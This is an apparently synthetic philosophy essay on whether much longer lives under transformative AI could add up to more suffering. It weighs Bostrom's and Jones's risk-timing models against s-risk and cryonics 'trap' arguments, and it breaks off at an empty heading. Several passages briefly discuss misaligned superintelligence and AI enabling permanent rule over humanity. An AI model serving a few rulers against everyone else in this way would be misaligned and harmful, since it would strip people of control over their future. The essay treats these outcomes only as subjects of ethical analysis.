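# Suffering Risks from Prolonged Survival: Could Longer Lives under Transformative AI Add Up to More Harm?

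## How a longer life can contain more harm

People who debate advanced AI mostly weigh the possibility that it kills everyone against the possibility that it helps people live far longer and better than they do now. They less often consider a third possibility, in which people live far longer but some of the things that make them suffer, or lead them to hurt others, remain, so the total harm can grow with the years.

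Suppose a woman of sixty has nerve pain that no treatment relieves, and she takes a new cure for ageing that does nothing for the pain. She could once have expected some 25 more years of pain, but now she can expect centuries of it, until an accident or a rare illness kills her. If the pain is a heavy burden on a life she is otherwise glad to have, the cure has made her far better off. If it crowds out everything else, the cure has made her future much worse unless she ends her life early, so it matters a great deal whether she can.

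Medicine could stop ageing before it can treat the woman's damaged nerve, because ageing and chronic pain are separate problems that researchers could solve decades apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects sufficiently advanced AI to bring cures for all diseases along with rejuvenation. If he is right, the woman's problem goes away, but curing ageing and disease would not end cruelty or bad government.

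Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AI to have ten times the industrial revolution's effect at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. The strongest form of transformative AI is superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

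Life extension is medical or other technology that makes people live much longer, chiefly by slowing or reversing ageing. It can lengthen lifespan, the years a person lives, far more than healthspan, the years a person spends in good health. The woman with nerve pain has gained a great deal of lifespan and arguably no healthspan. Enthusiasts tend to assume that the two will rise together. Eitan Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least a year of *healthy* life for every year lived. Gefen adds that scientists are far from convinced.

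### Adding up the years

Health economists score a year of life with a quality weight. Full health gets 1, a year no better than being dead gets 0, and a year worse than that gets a negative number. A year multiplied by its weight gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so two years at a weight of 0.5 count for as much as one year in full health. The value of a whole life is then the sum of its yearly weights:

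V = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T

Here q₁ is the weight of the first year, q₂ the weight of the second, and T the number of years. If every year has the same weight q, the sum is q × T.

Bostrom calculates a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years for people who permanently keep a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If T is 1,400, the life comes to +700 at a weight of +0.5 and −700 at a weight of −0.5. If T is 40, Bostrom's figure for the average remaining years of life today, the totals are +20 and −20. The added time therefore multiplies the total by 35, whether the life is good or bad.

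Bostrom assigns only positive weights to life before and after superintelligence, so an extra year can never count as a harm in those calculations. That assumption is fair for most people, but it leaves out anyone whose years are worse than not being alive.

Real lives mix good years with bad ones, and over a very long life the total can differ sharply from what the early years suggest. Suppose someone has 40 happy years at +0.8, then 1,360 years that are only slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1. The happy years add 32 and the later years subtract 136, for a total of −104. Or suppose someone has 50 terrible years at −0.8, then 1,350 good ones at +0.7. That life totals +905, so dying at the end of the fiftieth year would have been a great loss, even though every year until then had been below zero.

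A state is worse than death if it is so bad that, for the person in it, continuing is worse than not existing. On the scale above, such a state has a weight below zero. A person may still have good reason to endure it if it is going to end, so the clearest examples have no end in sight. *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Foundational Research Institute, a group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, describes torture for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape as arguably worse than dying in a car crash.

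A quality weight is a net figure: the good in a year minus the bad. Suppose each year of a pleasant life holds good things worth 0.9 and suffering worth 0.3, giving it a weight of +0.6. Over 40 years, that life contains 12 units of suffering and has a net value of 24. Over 1,400 years, it contains 420 units of suffering and has a net value of 840. The longer life contains 35 times as much suffering, but it is also much better overall. Showing that long lives contain more total suffering is therefore not enough to show that they are worse. That requires a further argument, either that the bad comes to exceed the good or that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness.

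(All of this treats the thousandth year of pain as no better and no worse than the first, which is open to dispute.)

Until now, death has limited these sums. Nobody on record has lived much past 122, so nobody has had more than about 122 years of pain, and a whole life of that length at −0.5 totals −61. Life extension raises the limit to −700 for a life of average length, and further for anyone who lives longer than average. It raises the limit on happiness equally, which people would welcome, but it also removes a protection against the worst suffering that one person could undergo.

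### Three ways for harm to grow

The simplest way a longer life can contain more harm is by having more bad years. Total suffering is the average amount per year times the number of years, so it falls only if the yearly amount shrinks by a larger factor than the lifespan grows. If people live twice as long, yearly suffering has to fall by more than half. If they have 1,400 years left instead of 40, it has to fall to less than a thirty-fifth. Even a tenfold cut, which would be a major medical achievement, would leave each person with three and a half times as much suffering over the rest of their life, though that life would very likely be far better than any life today.

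The woman with nerve pain may be able to refuse further treatment or end her life. A captive in a state worse than death can do neither, and old age no longer limits how long the captivity lasts. The Foundational Research Institute talk illustrates this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man called Matt wants Greta, a human mind running on a small computer, to operate her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up the rate at which time passes for her, and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt takes no pleasure in Greta's pain and only wants her to comply, so captivity of this kind does not depend on sadism. Its length should be measured by the time the captive experiences, and a digital mind might serve a very long sentence in an afternoon.

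Longer lives can also harm others. A person may live contentedly for a thousand years and harm others throughout, and institutions that never lose their founders may continue bad practices for as long. None of that harm appears in the long-lived person's own QALYs, which may be high. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* draws a parallel with the industrial revolution, which sped up economic growth and led to the suffering of billions of animals in factory farms, while the average quality of human life plausibly went up. DiGiovanni also expects that future technology may allow institutions more stable than any in history. The deaths of rulers and owners have forced bad institutions to change hands every few decades, though this has not reliably reformed them. Better medicine would not prevent this harm, since the people who live longer are not the ones suffering it.

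### When misery becomes a suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far, so one person's misery does not qualify, however long it lasts. The Foundational Research Institute talk explains the term using Bostrom's grid for sorting risks, whose axes are scope, the number of individuals a bad outcome affects, and severity, how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope, and the lifelong torture of a single prisoner is more severe but just as narrow. An s-risk lies at the far end of both axes, and the talk explicitly excludes Greta's story. Her confinement would have to be multiplied by many orders of magnitude to qualify, for instance across a vast population of minds like hers.

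Longer human lives probably don't amount to an s-risk by themselves. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive today spent 1,400 years in misery, they would endure about 11 trillion years of suffering. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but someone who counts the suffering of animals over hundreds of millions of years could reasonably doubt that it goes "far beyond" everything that has happened on Earth. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk would have to come from new beings. DiGiovanni points to space settlement and to digital minds, if such minds can suffer, and suggests that it might come about by accident, by intent or through natural processes that nobody stops. Longer lives would affect this risk mostly through harm to others, for example if the same people or institutions held on to power while those populations grew.

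Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. It is one kind of existential risk, which also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Most s-risks are existential risks too, but perhaps not all. The Foundational Research Institute talk gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might say that humanity has fulfilled its potential, in which case an s-risk has come true without an existential catastrophe. This is like the pleasant life with 420 units of suffering on the scale of a universe, except that some beings may get only the suffering, while the person living the pleasant life has the happiness too.

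### What AI developers say about lifespan

Leaders of the top AI companies now say they expect to help people live much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in November 2026 that "death becoming a choice" was possible, and predicted significant progress in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. In the same article, Elon Musk calls longevity an extremely solvable problem, arguing that the whole body ages together, since nobody has an old left arm and a young right one.

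Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given the most specific forecasts. At Davos in January 2025, he said that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and thought that AI might bring it about within five to ten years (TechSpot, 2025). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) recalls a similar remark to the American broadcaster CBS. In September 2026, he said that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years, according to Landon Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). By November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he was forecasting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Medical experts quickly objected. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate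 cancer* (2026) reports that some accept that AI could play an important part in fighting cancer and Alzheimer's but see no chance of complete cures within ten years, because clinical trials take so long.

A sales pitch is weak evidence about dates, but the date matters less to the question of harm than what comes with the extra years. Amodei's list includes mental illness, and if that forecast came true, it would remove one of the main reasons to expect long lives to go badly. Brockman's phrase, taken literally, describes a world in which people can still die when they want to. That would help the woman with nerve pain, but not a captive whose choices someone else controls.

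Some of the same people also acknowledge a risk of catastrophe. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the chance of human extinction is "not zero". Fortune also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% within three decades. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a phrase that would cover a world of long and miserable lives as well as extinction.

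### Four positions

People who take both prospects seriously weigh them in four different ways. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and argues that much longer and better lives are often worth a high risk of everyone dying. Others object that survival might trap people in lives worse than death, and that the comparison should include these lives as well as the good ones. Adherents of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering special or overriding importance, would generally put s-risks ahead of extinction risks. DiGiovanni sets out this case in detail. Those who put survival first often hold the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist in future. They answer that living people can still work out what matters and change course, and that extinction would end any chance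 of doing so.

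## The case for accepting extinction risk in exchange for longer, better lives

Bostrom compares building superintelligence soon to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because it assumes that people would be safe if they refused to play. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day and can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill him, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. How much risk he should accept depends on how long and how well he would live afterwards.

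On this account, everyone alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades. Superintelligence might kill everyone at once, or it might end ageing and disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

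The retort is true only of the people now living. Humanity has outlived every earlier generation and would presumably outlive this one too, so the argument depends heavily on the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills some eight billion people, and the loss of everyone who might have come after them doesn't count. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for a later paper, which he says he may never write. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds with moral status, which leaves most of the beings who might suffer in an s-risk out of the calculation.

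### The go/no-go rule

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone immediately. Without a launch, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful one, the average person has 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At that point a 3% chance of living 35 times as long exactly makes up for a 97% chance of dying today.

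The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Most of those deaths have external causes, such as accidents. If a person's yearly risk of death never changes, their life expectancy is one divided by that risk, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Lifespans would vary widely around this average, with about 7% of people dying in the first century and half within about 970 years. Bostrom considers the number conservative, since superintelligence could prevent many accidents too, though he told a reader that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. The exact figure matters little here, since a life expectancy of only 500 years would still put the limit at 92%.

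To include quality of life, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality weights of a year in each period. A person can expect q₀/m₀ QALYs without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

With equal weights, the limit is again 97%. It rises to 98.6% if life after launch is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

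The rule still gives high limits when the gain in lifespan is small. Suppose superintelligence fails to cure ageing and adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. The limit is 33% if those 60 years are no better than today's, 67% if they are twice as good and 93% if they are ten times as good. Even 33% is well above Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Bostrom has since told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would badly misread the model, which shows only that life expectancy goes up.

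### When to launch

Nobody really has to choose between now and never, so the other models ask how long to wait. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let p₀ be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety work cuts this chance by a fraction g every year. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A launch at time t gives people an expected number of remaining years of

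E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch time is the one at which E stops rising:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

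With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, r is 0.105, m₀ is 1/40 (0.025), and m₁ is 1/1,400 (about 0.0007). The number in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

The wait is short because ordinary mortality nearly cancels the gain in safety. In the first year, safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, but about 2.5% of people die, four in five of whom would have survived an immediate launch. The delay therefore loses about as many people as it saves, roughly two in a hundred, and even the best wait raises expected life only from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. A wait of three years would reduce expected life by less than 1% and bring the risk below 15%, so the eight months shouldn't be taken as a precise recommendation.

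Bostrom then refines the model in three steps. The table shows the best wait for three starting levels of risk, assuming safety progress of 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
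| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting at 3% means that a year counts for about 3% less with each year it lies in the future. This changes the argument more than the table suggests. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. The prize is no longer 35 times what people stand to lose but less than twice as much, and the limit in the go/no-go rule drops from 97% to about 44%. (Whether anyone *should* discount their own future in this way is a separate, ethical question.)

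If life after launch would also be of better quality, the best launch date moves earlier again. Once that life is good enough, making it a thousand times better changes the date little, because what matters by then is living to see it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, so that impatient people, who would accept a later launch if they expected only a longer life, want an earlier one.

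Few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. In the last row, Bostrom accounts for this by raising a person's total QALYs to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. On that scale, 35 times as much life is worth about 14 times as much. The waits grow longer, but the risk at launch is still between 18% and 21% in all three columns.

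Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress when researchers can finally study the actual system, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. He thinks the best plan is usually to reach the point where the system can be studied quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that real pauses could come too early, drive the work into military programmes, require oppressive enforcement or become a permanent ban.

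### Whether seventy years is enough

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that people would benefit from living for centuries. But according to what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person is like a cup that about seventy years of life will fill, so dying earlier is bad but there is little to gain from living much longer. The older "fair innings" view in bioethics holds that fairness requires giving everyone a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, whereas about seventy years would still fill the cup.

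If the full cup view is right, superintelligence should come significantly later. Success would be worth less, though people would still gain from a better quality of life. The old would gain little from a successful launch, and the young, who haven't had their seventy years, would lose the most if it failed.

Bostrom replies that the view confuses old age with the things that now come with it. People past seventy often have several illnesses, pain, loneliness and less independence, so it's not surprising if more years like that have limited appeal. He sees no reason for extra years to stop being valuable at seventy if medicine could restore someone's youthful health and their friends and family lived on too. He adds that even very old hospital patients tend to value their remaining time highly.

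This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a certain number of years is enough in itself. But on this view the value of an added year depends on what the year is like, and Bostrom reaches his favourable conclusion by assuming that it comes with health and company. The woman with untreatable nerve pain would get the years without the health. She could accept everything he says about the full cup and still doubt that a cure for ageing would do her much good.

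### Growth, mortality and Jones's model

In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones had already asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's first model, AI makes people 10% richer for every year they use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. In the model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money, so they should eventually stop using it.

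How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, as economists often assume, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, as in another standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk per year, they shouldn't use it at all under either assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar divide in a model where growth itself makes extinction more likely. When the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly, very little risk is worth taking, however fast the growth.

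In Jones's second model, people face a single extinction risk, when they adopt the AI. He assumes that the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, and he tries two rates of decline. In exchange for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% under the slower decline and 1.9% under the faster one. Even infinite wealth raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

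Jones then supposes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The limits for fast growth rise to 29% and 26.5%. More money can add only so much wellbeing to any one year, but a longer life adds more years. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are changes in a person's chance of dying. Most of the increase comes from the death rate's effect on discounting. He discounts the future at a net rate of 1%, and a 1% death rate raises the effective rate to 2%, so a steady stream of wellbeing is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times one year's wellbeing. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 times. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of 25%, even if incomes don't rise.

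Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls as he gives the future more weight, even for infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations live longer too. This result depends on the strong assumption that a society which turns the AI down keeps its old death rate forever, however many centuries it has to find a safer way of lowering it. Jones himself says it might be best to delay until the risk is lower, but his models don't allow for that.

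In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that people who value their lives at the usual rates would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Under most of his assumptions, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Bostrom's timing model also suggests that safety work is very valuable to people alive today. If the starting risk is 20% and researchers can cut it by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay before launch grows from eight months to 2.6 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 3%.

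### Consent

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy presumably decides for himself whether to have the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He doubts that Bostrom would get it. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

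Bostrom has answered a similar objection from a reader. He says that the patient makes the decision, but an analysis of the options can still help. Likewise, an analysis of the options for AI can be useful whoever ought to decide. He adds that the actual outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it gives nobody the right to act on the result, which differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and his formula shows roughly how much preferences can differ. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about four years. Someone who expects to live another 10 should want to launch at once, even if the risk were 48%. Unlike two heart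 patients, who could each choose for themselves, these people would have to share one launch date.

Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown his conclusions if anyone objects to them. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In his replies to readers, Bostrom goes further, saying he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more complex view, like one party in a "moral parliament", and that its implications are worth working out. Häggström answers that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first.

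### Concern for descendants

Many living people care about what happens after they die. To test how much this matters, one of Bostrom's readers programmed the timing model and closely reproduced the original results. The reader then assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the case with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. People could still expect an average of 1,008 more years of life, about 25 times what they can expect today. The loss would fall very unevenly, since about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every launch in the basic model comes at least 28 years later.

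Bostrom discusses concern for others, but mainly for people already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He agrees that some people simply don't want humanity to end, but says their wishes belong in the analysis of existential risk that he has put off. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. All of this may be true, but in the rerun even a mild concern for the future is enough to turn a rush into a delay of more than a decade.

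The reader who reran the model also noticed that it gives the same result if "97% risk" means that 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that bargain monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations has reason to prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom answers that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both replies explain why the bargain looks bad, but neither gives a reason to prefer the gamble with extinction once future people count. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population like a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and he says that people who see a difference might want stricter limits.

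### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom's main models compare superintelligence with a world in which people keep dying at today's rate. One critic asked why he tests many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that medicine will slow ageing in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with an 80% starting risk, the best pause would grow from about six years to 18 if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, and to 34 if the discount rate were also halved. More modest progress would also lengthen the wait. In his basic model, doubling people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 extends it from eight months to about six and a half years.

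He agrees with his critics that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but says progress has been slow so far. AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as a reason to pause as late as possible. He also worries that a war or an engineered pandemic could wreck civilisation in the meantime. The critic's question still has no answer, though. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years. If AI weaker than superintelligence can do that, people who care only about their own survival have good reason to use it first and delay superintelligence.

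### No outcome worse than death

Bostrom and Jones both assume that no outcome is worse than death, and this matters more here than any assumption the critics above attack. Bostrom stipulates that both quality weights are positive, and in his models the only effect of a failed launch is that everyone dies. At worst, people lose the roughly 40 years they would otherwise have had, and at best they gain 1,400. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the value of being alive so that people prefer life.

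The assumption matters most when Bostrom discusses misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with human interests. His limits all refer to the risk of extinction, and he points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He concludes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, plausibly as high as 100%. That would make sense if the survivors had lives worth living. But if their lives had a negative weight, the long lifespans that make success so valuable in the model would make survival worse than extinction.

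## The case that survival can trap people in lives worse than death

In the debate over cryonics, philosophers were already arguing about whether a chance of much longer life could leave someone worse off than dying. Cryonics means freezing people, or only their brains, soon after they die, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Cryonics organisations have frozen hundreds of people and signed up thousands more, for $80,000 or more each. The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* points out that they have yet to revive anyone.

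Advocates of cryonics often say that the customer has nothing to lose. Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor who first seriously proposed cryonics, wrote in 1964 that with bad luck the frozen would stay dead, as they would have in the grave, and with good luck they would wake up to centuries of life. Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, calls this the standard argument. In game theory terms, it makes cryonics a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. If that's right, even a slim chance of revival justifies signing up, provided the price is small compared with the value of those extra centuries.

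### Story's trap argument

Story defines a trap as a situation in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person is unable to end it. He says people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are often trapped, as are prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. The woman with nerve pain would be trapped only if her pain crowded out everything else and something also prevented her from dying.

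Story starts from the premise that death isn't the worst thing that can happen to someone. He thinks this is uncontroversial, because philosophers who disagree about why death is bad, or whether it is bad at all, still agree that death can be better than a life of overwhelming and unending pain. He then observes that frozen people have little control over how they wake up. Others must look after the body, possibly for centuries, and the organisation that froze it may not be the one that revives it.

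The argument also needs traps that are realistic enough to worry about. Story ignores the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose makers punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence suggests it. He also ignores a botched revival that ends after a few minutes of pain and confusion, since that is hardly worse than never waking up.

He takes two other cases seriously. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive someone as a rare source of knowledge about the past and hurt them badly while studying them. In the other, a company uploads a customer's mind to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed, and it won't let its profitable residents delete themselves. After 50 years of ordinary time, the customer has been through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. An earlier version of the argument, by Story (2022) in *Cryonics*,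 includes two traps that don't depend on anyone acting maliciously. Freezing might damage a customer's brain, and advanced medicine might then keep them alive with severe dementia for centuries. Or a revived person might find the new society unbearable but live under an enforceable ban on suicide.

If any of these could really happen, cryonics can leave a customer much worse off than death, and the bet isn't free. Story doesn't need to say how likely a trap is, because the standard argument claims that there is no way to lose. (He compares his objection to a familiar one against Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because of the possible reward: believing for selfish reasons might send you to hell.)

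Cryonics could still be a good bet with some risk attached, but Story thinks its defenders would then have to give reasons for believing that traps are unlikely. The good intentions of today's cryonics organisations aren't enough, because society will probably change a great deal before anyone can revive the dead. Nobody has shown that traps are likely, either. The available estimates mostly concern whether the technology will work, rather than what life would be like after revival. For example, according to the Cryonics Society, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival.

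Some people reject cryonics because they fear being trapped in a future worse than death. A commenter in *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?* would ask for cremation for this reason even if cryonics were free and took only a ten-question form, but accepts that cryonics may suit people who fear death more and such futures less. At least one person who recruits for cryonics also takes this fear seriously. In an online poll called *Survey*, the recruiter asked for the most negative plausible stories in which cryonics works, partly to avoid persuading anyone for whom it wasn't right.

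Ettinger told people who feared they might dislike the future that they could always kill themselves or go back into the freezer. People are trapped when they can do neither. Story adds that suicide isn't easy even for people who are free to choose it, so a revived person could be deeply miserable, and worse off than dead, without being trapped.

### Judging a life in advance

Story's other argument applies even if nothing goes wrong. Some experiences change people so much that they cannot judge beforehand how good those experiences will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these experiences transformative, and the usual example is having a first child. New parents learn what parenthood is like and also come to want different things. Someone who dreads giving up travel may care much less about travel once the baby arrives.

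Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative as well. Story compares the cryonics customer to a person in 400 BCE wondering whether it would be good to live in the United States today. It might be very good, but that person would know too little to tell, and living there would change the standards they judged it by. Story therefore denies that anyone can simply assign a positive value to revival, as the standard argument does, though he doesn't predict that revived people would feel lost. It can still be rational to choose cryonics out of curiosity about the future, as ethnographers have found many customers do, but that is different from choosing it because you expect to benefit.

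The same doubt applies to the quality weights in Bostrom's models, which nobody can check in advance. But a frozen person would skip the intervening years, while people who lived through a launch would experience the changes as they happened and could adjust to at least some of them. Not knowing what a future life would be like also gives no more reason to expect a bad one than a good one.

People who judge a hard life from outside may be too gloomy about it. Some participants in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, an online discussion, pointed out that many of our ancestors were born into conditions we might call worse than death and generally made the best of them. In the study of very old hospital patients that Bostrom cites against the full cup view, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent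 health. The people who made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. So some lives that look like traps to us would probably be worth living.

Severe and constant pain, by contrast, is bad under almost any set of preferences. People can know more about the worst lives than about the best ones, so the trap argument is a more serious problem for Bostrom's models than the argument from transformative experience.

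### The fourth outcome

Readers of Bostrom's paper raised much the same objection in 2026. One wrote that the paper compares three possibilities: people live and die as they do now, AI gives everyone a long life, or AI kills everyone. The reader added a fourth, in which AI makes things much worse than death, for example by leaving large numbers of people in servitude they can't escape.

This reader thinks such outcomes are typical of near-misses in alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. In one near-miss, which the reader thinks is becoming more likely every day, an AI faithfully obeys a few powerful people, who then rule everyone else forever. Ordinary safety work may do little to prevent that. In Bostrom's timing models, the danger from AI shrinks as researchers learn to control the system, but better control could make the danger of permanent rule worse by giving the rulers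 a more reliable tool.

Other readers doubted that rulers would behave so badly. One argued that once machines can do every job better than people, there is no economic reason to keep servants. Much then depends on whether the powerful are sadistic or merely selfish. A selfish ruler might give everyone eternal life in luxury and brainwash them into gratitude, which this reader considered far better than a world with death and suffering. The first reader replied that powerful people want to feel dominant over *other people*, and suggested staged wars, altered minds and selective breeding as possibilities, but admitted having nothing specific in mind. Someone else asked how veganism was doing, as a test of how kindly a stronger species treats a weaker one.

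None of this yields a probability, but the outcome doesn't require every ruler to be cruel. If many people held that much power, some could be generous and others vicious, and their subjects might be unable to move from one ruler to another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates permanent human disempowerment from extinction. It describes a catastrophe by whether people survive, whether civilisation still works and whether people have any meaningful control over their future. Those three measures are not enough to identify lives worse than death, since people without power could be comfortable or in agony. The selfish ruler's grateful subjects have lost all control, but if their lives feel good to them, many people would consider those lives good.

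Another reader thought that the medicine in Bostrom's paper could also be used to harm people. Bostrom imagines treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, destroy every tumour cell without side effects and restore worn joints and clogged arteries. In a prison, the same treatments could repair a victim's injuries as quickly as a torturer caused them, and neither old age nor illness would end the torture. Bostrom's models give everyone who survives a launch the same low death rate, which for such a prisoner would mean more years of torture.

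### Whether such outcomes are "arcane"

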